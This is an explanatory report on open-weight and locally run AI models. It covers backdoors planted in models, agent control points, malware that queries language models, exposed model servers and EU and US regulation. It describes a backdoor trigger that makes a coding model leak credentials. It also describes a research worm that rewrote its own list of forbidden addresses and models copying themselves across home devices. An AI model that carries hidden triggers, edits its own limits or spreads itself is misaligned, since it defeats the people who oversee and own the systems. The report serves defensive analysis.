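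Testing a model's behaviour can also miss a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular trigger sets off. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the trigger made the model disclose a project's credentials. The researchers warned that almost none of the security tools companies now run would detect this. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe also planted a backdoor, by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Both experiments demonstrated what an attacker could do and did not measure how many models in use have backdoors.

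If researchers find such a backdoor in a popular fine-tuned model, the site hosting the model can remove its page and post a warning. Companies that built their own versions then have to work out whether they copied the backdoor, which is difficult when nobody knows a model's ancestry, according to Help Net Security's report on Cisco's toolkit. Microsoft and NVIDIA add that attackers may use the same warning, so companies have to move quickly. Attackers who learn the trigger could try it on every system that still uses the model.

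Because corrected weights may come too late, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls that a company can change quickly on its own systems, including input and output filters, limits on access and request rates, and human oversight. A company that follows this advice takes over much of a hosted provider's work, but only for its own copy of the model. It may also carry more of the legal risk. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the US law firm Cooley, notes that self-hosted models may come without a provider's promise to cover losses from harmful or inaccurate outputs.

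Microsoft and NVIDIA both benefit when companies run open-weight models, so their admission that safeguards are lost is more credible. But their advice can only help organisations that want to control their models.

### The case for models that nobody can withdraw

Permanence is also one of the main reasons to use open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, but acknowledges that they also make it impossible to keep the models from criminals.

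Some companies now rely heavily on open-weight models, which they can keep using whatever happens to the developer. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 per cent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because developers cannot revoke or update them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports both his argument and Nvidia's reply that people can misuse closed systems too. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports both points. The agents that carried it out ran on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. But OpenAI could restrict those models afterwards,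 which it could not have done with published copies.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published that month, concedes that developers lose control of the weights they release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It supports open weights, arguing that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3. Many of them sell chips, computing or services for open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Fable 5 shutdown was an example of the kind of failure they describe.

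The argument from research is stronger. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best then available. Researchers who keep the weights can also repeat an experiment years later, whereas a provider may have changed or retired a hosted model by then. Anyone with copies of the Gemma models from 2025 can still ask them Blackburn's question and measure how often they invent an accusation. If Google had only hosted Gemma, removing it could have ended such tests.

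## Agents that run without the model provider

A downloaded model that only writes text can do little until someone acts on the text. An agent connects the model to a program that can act on the text directly, by opening files, running commands, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. If the model runs on the operator's own hardware, its provider is not involved.

### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills. A program sends the model the task and a list of actions, such as reading an email or making a payment. The model replies with text proposing one, such as opening the latest email from the electricity company. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is finished, or when the program reaches a limit such as a maximum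 number of steps.

The program around the model, not the model, accesses the bank account. The program can reject any payment above a set amount or wait for a person to approve each one. These rules hold only if the agent cannot edit that program.

With a hosted model, each pass through the agent's loop sends a new request to the provider. If paying a bill takes 12 passes, the provider has 12 chances to refuse. One refusal stops the agent but does not reverse a payment already made. The provider can also see more than in an ordinary chat, because each request normally repeats the agent's earlier actions and their results, including the contents of the emails.

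### Who can still stop it

With a local model, other people can still interrupt the loop, but each of them controls only part of it.

| Who | Agent with a hosted model | Local model with internet access | Local model, fully offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Can refuse the next request | No control | No control |
| Person at the machine | Can close the program or switch off the machine | Same | Same |
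| Operating system's permissions | Can block files, programs and devices | Same | Same |
| Network owner | Can cut the connection, which also stops the model | Can cut the agent off from services, but the model keeps running | Nothing to cut |
| Services the agent uses | Can cancel its credentials | Same | Not involved |

The person at the machine has the most direct control over an agent, but has to be there and know that something is wrong. An agent may run overnight on a server in a locked room. The agent may also have started other programs that keep running after someone closes it.

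Permissions can limit what an agent does without anyone monitoring it. An administrator can give the agent an account that can open only one folder. On a home laptop, however, people often run an agent under their own account, which lets it do almost anything they can. Permissions also don't protect against misuse by the administrator.

An agent that runs without the model provider uses credentials, such as passwords or API keys, to access services like banks, email and code-sharing sites. Each company can cancel the credentials for its own service. It can see what the agent does there but not the prompts behind it, so a bank can question a payment without knowing why the agent made it. If the agent uses five services, five companies may have to cut it off separately, whereas the provider of a hosted model could stop the agent on all of them by refusing its requests.

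An agent running on an offline laptop can damage only what the laptop can reach, such as its files and attached devices, and no outside company can observe or interrupt it. An agent with a local model and internet access can send messages, buy things and publish posts, but nearly all those actions pass through companies that can refuse them.

The connection can also fail in the middle of a task. An agent with a hosted model then stops at its next request to the model, while one with a local model can keep editing files and may send its queued emails when the connection returns. Unplugging the router therefore limits what a local agent can reach but does not stop it.

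### Robots that carry their own model

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device in June 2025. The model runs on the robot's own computer and needs no network connection, so a weak signal does not delay the robot. Its loop resembles the bill-paying agent's, but the input includes camera images and the actions are movements.

When a model runs on the robot itself, Google cannot refuse individual movements as it can refuse requests to a model on its servers. The remaining controls work without a network, and most are older than language models. An emergency stop button cuts power to the motors or brings them to a controlled halt, whatever the model outputs. Separate controllers can cap speed and force, and Google has said it connects its robotics models to low-level safety controllers.

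These controls deal with physical danger better than with bad instructions. A robot can pour bleach into a drinks bottle without exceeding any limit on speed or force. The stop button also needs someone close enough to press it, and stopping can itself cause harm if a walking robot falls or an arm drops its load. An operator can add a wireless stop that halts a whole warehouse of robots remotely, as long as the wireless link works.

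### Malicious programs that call a hosted model

Criminals and spies have started to build language models into malware. The malware runs on a victim's computer, sends prompts to a model, and uses the answers to decide what to do next. In most known examples, an outside company hosts the model, so that company can interrupt the attack.

The clearest example of real use dates from June 2025, when Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware that Google named PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LAMEHUG. It was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in live operations. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5-Coder, but *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the model ran on Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face could therefore refuse the requests,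 although Alibaba could not recall the weights.

Malware that calls a hosted service usually carries an API key, which investigators can search for and providers can cancel. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini notes that most of these were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally left a key inside. The search also turned up MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and may be the oldest known malware of this type. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had deployed it.

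Some newer programs depend less on a single key. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, used Google's Gemini to operate a victim's phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that Google had disabled the assets associated with it, but that the program's operators could send new Gemini keys to infected phones without reinstalling anything. Google may therefore have to cancel keys more than once.

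CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's security research group Talos analysed in 2026, chooses its next move by a vote among DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the copy Talos examined contained placeholder keys, so the researchers never saw it attack a real target. If the program tolerates a missing vote, all four providers would have to refuse its requests to stop the models from guiding it.

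Another program that Talos found, VOLTA-AUTODOXER, steals passwords and personal records and has a model rank the victim's valuables. It uses Claude by default through OpenRouter. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* reports that it tries two other models if Claude refuses, and can send the stolen data to the criminal without any analysis. OpenRouter could close the account the program uses, but the theft would still succeed.

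### Malicious programs built for a local model

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype that Md Raz, a doctoral student, and colleagues at New York University had built to show what such an attack could look like (NYU Tandon, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*). Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports that open models produced all the malicious code without a jailbreak.

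PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, through Ollama. OpenAI had no account to ban and no requests to examine, as Tom's Hardware noted in *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* before the program's origin was known. Only the owner of the machine running the model, or of the network between that machine and the victim's, could have cut it off. SecurityWeek noted that the attack was unlikely to work on most networks because a typical computer could not run the model.

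A 2026 prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It carried an open-weight model that fits on one graphics processor. The researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), it spread to an average of 20.4 machines per trial over 15 week-long trials, although only 44 per cent of its attempts to break into a machine succeeded.

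The researchers put a list of forbidden addresses in the worm's code, and the worm rewrote the list without being instructed to. A limit stored in an agent's own files is therefore a weak way to stop it. Better controls are placed where the agent can't change them, in the network or in other machines' permissions. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that organisations can also look for their weaknesses before an attacker does and divide their networks into small sections. Small devices on the test network relied on infected machines with graphics processors to run the model, so disconnecting those machines would probably have stopped much of the activity.

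Home devices may be harder to protect because nobody administers them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether a model could copy itself across smart ovens and cheap television boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when attempting the whole sequence. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, completed the sequence, but only in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

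Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Their employer, Anthropic, sells hosted models and has an interest in warnings about local ones. Their point about shutting such a program down does not depend on the date. It would have no central point to switch off, so each device's owner would have to stop it separately.

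The faster the program spreads, the faster owners would have to remove it. If the number of copies would double every *T* days if none were removed, and there are plenty of devices left to infect, the number shrinks only if the average copy survives for less than *T* ÷ ln 2 days, or about 1.44 × *T*. Zhou and Freeman expect doubling to take days. If it took three days, owners would have to clean or unplug infected devices within about 4.3 days on average. An IT department might manage that, but few people would notice within a week that a home appliance such as an oven was running a language model.

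| Program | Who ran the model | Who could cut it off | Known use against real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | Google | Google, until the operators changed keys | Unclear |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Four providers | Each provider, for its own model | None observed |
| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | Several providers, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter or the providers | Unclear |
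| PromptLock | Whoever controlled the Ollama server | Owner of that machine or network | None, a university prototype |
| Toronto worm | The infected machines | Owners of the machines and network | None, a laboratory test |

The only program clearly used against real victims called a hosted model, and the two that ran local models came from universities. This is consistent with the view that attackers still find hosted models easier to use and better. But it also reflects how investigators search, because they look for providers' API keys, and a program that uses a local model doesn't contain one.

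Attackers do use local models in other ways. In one of the few reported cases from real operations, Google found that the Chinese group UNC6508 installs open-weight models in its victims' cloud accounts. The victim or the cloud provider could shut those models down once either noticed them.

### Local model servers open to the internet

Some people leave their models open to strangers by mistake. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to count the servers exposed this way. Their study, *Silent Brothers*, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 separate hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

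Far fewer servers are in steady use. Scans found 36 per cent of the hosts only once. About 13 per cent, or some 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the observations.

More than 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to propose actions in the format an agent program expects. SentinelOne treats this as a sign that people have connected the models to other software, and ranks such servers as the most serious risk if they lack a password. Advertised tool calling is weaker evidence than SentinelOne suggests, because it describes only what the model can write. An agent also needs a program to carry out the proposed actions, and an outside scan often cannot detect one.

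Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that the researchers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those instructions could enable harmful activity. That is about 2 per cent of all the models observed. At least 201 hosts used a standard set of instructions for removing a model's safeguards. The scans showed how people had set up their servers, but did not show what anyone asked the models to do.

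Anyone who finds an open server can use it without an account, at the owner's expense. The owner can end this by changing the setting back, but someone has to tell them first. Large cloud companies hosted about 32 per cent of the servers, and these companies know their customers and can disable the machines.

The remaining hosts are harder to reach. By one classification, 56 per cent of the hosts were on the networks of telecom companies, including those that serve homes. An internet company usually knows which customer has an address and could forward a warning, but a security researcher sees only the address, which may soon be reassigned to someone else. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the hosts, depending on the method. They describe no campaign to notify the owners, and one could have reached only some of them because so many were unidentified.

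The most common models on these servers were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and their developers, Meta, Alibaba and Google, cannot reach the owners either. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Reuters that developers are not responsible for every misuse but still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and provide tools to reduce them.

### Why few reports prove little

The public evidence on misuse of local models consists mainly of prototypes, laboratory tests, a few cases from real operations and a census of badly configured servers. Nobody has published a count of local misuse comparable to the providers' reports on the accounts they ban. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the open servers to an iceberg, and described some of their use as "obviously criminal". The comparison fits only if the hidden part is large, which the census could not measure.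 The census also missed every local model kept private, as most presumably are.

A lack of reported misuse is weaker evidence that misuse is rare when models run locally than when a provider hosts them. If each of *N* cases independently has a chance *q* of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − *q*) to the power of *N*. If 100 people misuse a hosted model and the provider has a one in ten chance of catching and reporting each case, the chance of no reports is about 1 in 38,000, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that there was much less misuse. If 100 people misuse local models and each case has a one in a thousand chance of becoming public, the chance of no reports is about 90 per cent. A lack of reports would then be likely whether there were 100 cases or none.

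These probabilities are invented, and the real ones vary with the type of misuse. The same reasoning also doesn't support the claim that local misuse is common. Attackers who break into computers leave files that investigators can examine. Talos searches malware for embedded prompts as well as links to providers, and a program that uses a local model may contain such prompts too. Fraudulent emails are less informative because their text rarely reveals which model wrote them. If someone plans a fraud with a model on a laptop and carries it out by hand, the only record of the model's part may be on that laptop, where the police would find it only if they already had a reason to look.

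## European Union rules applied to local models

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers artificial intelligence in nearly every industry, relies heavily on records of what a system has done. It also calls for companies to correct or withdraw faulty systems after releasing them. The Act does not exempt a system just because it runs locally, but some of its duties are hard to carry out without an ongoing connection to the system.

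The Act places most duties on a "provider" or a "deployer". AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a plain-text copy of the original law, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both, because building a system for its own use also counts as putting it into service.

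The Act also treats models and systems separately. Qwen and Llama are general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into products. A program that uses Qwen to rank job applicants is a high-risk system, because the Act lists hiring, along with marking exams, among the uses that need the strictest safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems have many more duties than developers of general-purpose models, so the Act may regulate the same weights more strictly on one machine than on another, depending on how they are used.

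### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. According to its preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
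| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

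A high-risk system that is already in use when the new duties start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This exemption could last longer for local models, because a company that runs a fixed copy of an open-weight model can leave its system unchanged for years. The provider of a hosted model may replace the model that a customer's system uses, and whether that counts as a significant change would depend on the case.

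### The duties that assume continuing contact

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the purposes of these logs, including spotting risks and helping the provider monitor the system after release. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 26 sets the same limit for deployers. If the logs are on a customer's server, the customer must therefore keep them, but neither article requires the customer to send them to the provider.

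Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system, taking it out of service or disabling it. A recall could therefore meet this definition without reaching every copy. An email asking customers to delete the system might qualify, although a regulator could still find that the provider should have done more.

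Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review evidence of how its system performs after release. The evidence can come from deployers and other sources, so the provider does not need direct access to the system. The Omnibus removed a plan for a single mandatory monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

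| Duty | Company with an open-weight model on its own server, in a high-risk use | Private person at home | Phone maker's built-in assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Company can keep them | Nobody has the duty | No duty unless the use is high-risk |
| Correction and recall | Company can stop its own system | Nobody has the duty | No duty unless the use is high-risk |
| Monitoring after release | Company can monitor its own use | Nobody has the duty | No duty unless the use is high-risk |
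| Incident reports on systemic-risk models | Model's developer, for incidents it hears about | Model's developer, for incidents it hears about | Unlikely to apply, because the models are small |
| Restriction or recall of the model | Developer can stop its own distribution but can't reach the copy | Developer can stop its own distribution but can't reach the copy | Maker can send an update, if the phone installs it |

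### A company that ranks job applicants

Suppose a recruitment firm downloads Qwen, runs it on its own server and builds a program that ranks applicants. Alibaba developed the model, but the firm put the system into service, so the firm is both provider and deployer of the system. It keeps the logs on its own disks, can check the rankings for errors and can switch the program off. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it, which they can do from inside the firm. The Act does not require Alibaba to be able to stop it remotely.

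The firm may have more trouble getting information about the model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider will need. The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. Read literally, this requires Alibaba to have an agreement with every firm that uses Qwen for hiring, although it does not know who they are. A standard licence might be enough, but the text is unclear on this. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

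The gap in control is wider if a software company sells the same program to 200 recruitment firms, each of which installs it on its own server. The software company is then the provider and its customers are deployers. The company has to monitor the program, but it learns only what its customers report or what the program sends back. It can disable a faulty copy only if it built in a way to do so or if the customer cooperates. Its contracts could require customers to report problems and help disable faulty copies. It could also make the program check a licence server each day, but that would make customers less independent.

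Under Article 26 of the AI Act, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, a deployer that cannot reach the provider after a serious incident must report the incident to the authorities itself. A recruitment firm would therefore have to report a serious breach of discrimination law if its software supplier had gone bankrupt. The deployer must also monitor the system, so a local deployment is still monitored as long as the deployer obeys the law.

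An isolated deployment of a closed model raises much the same problems as the software company's program. The Act would not apply to a European army that used such a system exclusively for military purposes.

### A private person at home

Article 2(10) of the AI Act exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer also excludes such use. Someone who runs a model on a laptop to plan holidays or write stories therefore does not have to keep logs or report incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments kept this exemption.

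The exemption depends on what the person is doing, wherever the computer is. A freelance recruiter who uses the same laptop to rank candidates is working, so the exemption no longer applies. If the recruiter has turned a general chat program into a hiring tool, Article 25 also makes them the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 they would have to assess the system, document it and register it in an EU database before using it. Few freelancers will know about these duties. The authorities might learn of the tool only if a candidate complains, and a rejected candidate may have no way of knowing that a model was used.

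Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, so the Act usually does not apply to a volunteer who publishes a free program for chatting with local models. The exemption does not cover systems that are for high-risk uses, fall under one of the Act's bans, or are subject to its transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images. It also does not cover models themselves, so a developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on a narrower exemption.

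### The assistant on a phone

A phone maker's assistant is usually not high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a "safety component", one of the features that can make a product high-risk. A product also does not become high-risk merely because it needs outside checks on radio interference, which helps phone makers. A maker such as Apple therefore has no duty under Article 72 to monitor its assistant. It would probably also have had no duty under Article 20 to withdraw the faulty news summaries of 2025, even if that article had applied then.

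The transparency rules do apply. An assistant that generates images must mark them in a form that software can detect. The Omnibus gives makers until December 2, 2026 to add this feature to systems on the market before August 2. A phone can add the mark without the server check that Microsoft uses in Paint.

The maker may also have duties as the developer of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a rough test. A model that can generate text normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations. A common estimate of the computation is:

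*calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × training tokens*

By this estimate, a model with 3 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens. Some phone models may therefore legally count as general-purpose models. They are very unlikely to reach the systemic-risk threshold, which is 100 times higher, so their makers would not have to report incidents under Article 55.

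The position changes if another company uses the built-in model for a high-risk purpose. Suppose a website ranks job applicants with Gemini Nano in the recruiter's Chrome browser. The website's owner is then the provider of a high-risk system, but Google can replace the model without telling the owner, who would have to keep testing for changes. A new model that affected the system's compliance might count as a "substantial modification" and require a fresh assessment. A vendor's power to update a model can therefore make compliance harder for others. The recruitment firm with a fixed copy of Qwen does not have this problem.

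When someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the European Union's Omnibus requires the company to give the new provider documentation, warn it of known failures and allow it technical access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may make such a change. Vendors will probably do so in their terms, leaving app developers without this help.

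The Omnibus also gives the AI Office supervision of systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Google's use of Gemini Nano in Chrome seems to fit this rule. It is less clear whether a phone's built-in assistant does, because one exception covers AI related to products under certain EU laws, including the law on radio equipment. National authorities might therefore continue to supervise the assistant.

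### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

Many local users run models that someone else has fine-tuned. The Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model. If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training used and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 calculations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk.

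Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so by the estimate above the modifier would need about a third as many training tokens as the original developer to meet the threshold. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion. Someone who trains on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each uses 100 million, one 50,000th of that. The Commission accepted that few modifications would currently meet the threshold.

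Removing a model's refusals takes little computation, so a person who does this and republishes the weights would normally not become the model's provider. The original developer is still responsible, but only for the version it released. Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, although the threshold makes sense for the thousands of hobbyists and small firms that adapt models harmlessly and would have faced heavy paperwork if it were much lower.

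A company that modifies a model can still become the provider of a system. If the recruitment firm fine-tuned Qwen on a few hundred past applications, it would use far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, so it would have no duties as a model developer. It would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider because of what it uses the model for.

### What the Act asks of developers that publish weights

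Article 53 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the first two. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

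The European Commission's guidelines interpret the AI Act's open-source exemption strictly. A licence does not qualify if it permits only research use, for example, or if it requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. Apache 2.0, which Google now uses for Gemma, should qualify. Meta's Llama licences probably do not, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model.

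The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Developers of the strongest open-weight models therefore have the same incident-reporting duty under the Act as Anthropic or OpenAI, although they cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and that take the developer's release plans into account. One example is to publish the weights only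 after the developer has learned from more limited access.

The code calls for developers to gather information about their model's effects after release. Its suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, offering rewards for reported flaws, and searching public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A developer can do all of this without access to anyone's machine. These methods could have turned up the PromptLock prototype, which someone had uploaded where researchers could find it, but they would be unlikely to reveal a fraud planned on an offline laptop.

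The code also gives a developer two days to send the AI Office a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report a death. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that never learns of an incident does not miss the deadline. This avoids punishing companies for what they cannot know, but it makes a lack of reports weak evidence that a model is safe.

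Even this reporting depends on which developers sign the code. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and no leading Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August. The Act still applies to these companies if they supply their models in the EU, but a Chinese developer with no European office might ignore a request from the Commission.

### What recalling a model would mean

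The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, allows it to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request.

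The developer of a hosted model could comply within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and a phone maker could send out an update. The developer of an open-weight model could do little more than hinder further downloads.

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, although Article 93 applies both words to models. If the Commission applied the definition of recall to models, the developer would have to take measures aimed at disabling downloaded copies, and a public notice asking people to delete them might be enough. A fine for failing to disable every copy would be hard to defend in court, because the developer has no way to do so. The Commission could still penalise a developer that kept the download page open, or that should have tested the model more carefully before publishing it.

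### The ban on intimate and child abuse imagery

The Omnibus adds two bans that apply from December 2, 2026. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for work such as police investigations. The bans are relevant to local models because many image generators run on home computers.

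The bans prohibit a provider from releasing a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also may not release a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover anything that falls under its bans.

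The Omnibus's preamble lists possible safeguards, only some of which work locally. A developer can remove sexual images from the training data or train the model to refuse, and both protections last until someone changes the weights. Abuse detection normally requires a server. The preamble suggests that providers with effective control over a system, for instance through a website, could also monitor and report misuse. It calls for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source, so lawmakers evidently knew that a provider cannot repair downloaded copies.

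Much will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. If a program checks its images with a separate filter, a user may be able to disable the filter by editing one line of code. A regulator could reasonably call that edit insignificant, which would make the filter an inadequate safeguard for a local tool. Retraining the model on thousands of new images looks more significant, but once someone has published the result as a small add-on file, other users only have to download it.

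The person who publishes such a file may fall outside the ban, because it applies to AI systems and the file is only part of one. The Act also defines supply on the market as a commercial activity, even when the product is free, and a hobbyist who uploads an add-on anonymously may not be acting commercially. A company that sells an "undressing" app has a much weaker claim to fall outside the ban, whether the app runs on a server or on the customer's phone. App stores could remove the app, and the authorities could fine the company.

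Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material. Someone who does this at work, or sells the results, is a deployer and is covered by the ban. Someone who makes such images at home for personal reasons apparently is not, because the Act exempts personal use and the Omnibus did not change that. According to the preamble, that person may still be committing a crime, and possessing child sexual abuse material is already an offence across the EU. Enforcement against home users therefore falls mostly to the police.

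## United States and Chinese rules applied to local models

Whether a rule still works once a model runs on a user's own machine depends largely on what the rule regulates. Some laws punish a person's conduct, so a home user who makes illegal images can be prosecuted wherever the software ran. Other rules in the United States and China regulate services offered to the public or the companies that develop models. Many of the American rules come from the states, and California has passed the most relevant ones.

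### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that respond like a person and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Its duties fall on the "operator", which the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. The term covers a company that offers a chatbot to others, but not one that runs a model for its own purposes.

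The definition does not mention servers, so a company that sells a companion app running entirely on the phone has the same duties as one that offers a companion on a website. The app can carry out several of these duties offline, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, checking for signs of suicidal thoughts with a local filter, and showing a crisis line number.

The reporting requirement is harder to meet. From July 2027 the company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times it referred users to crisis services. A hosted service can count the referrals in its own logs. With an on-device companion, each phone would have to keep a count and send it when connected, and the total would omit phones that never connect. The report may not contain personal information, so each phone would need to send only its count.

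If someone downloads an open-weight model and has it play a partner or friend, there may be no operator. The model's developer published a file, and the user is not offering the chatbot to anyone else. The maker of the chat program is more likely to count as an operator, because the law describes a platform simply as one that "allows a user to engage with companion chatbots". The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as technical assistance, but a general chat program has many uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts that it will remain unclear which general-purpose products the law covers. Anyone injured by a breach can sue, so a court may eventually decide.

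In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's duties towards minors with stricter rules known as Adam's Law. The old duties applied only when the company knew that a user was a minor, which the maker of an offline app would rarely know. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the new rules require companies either to determine each user's age by specified methods or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027.

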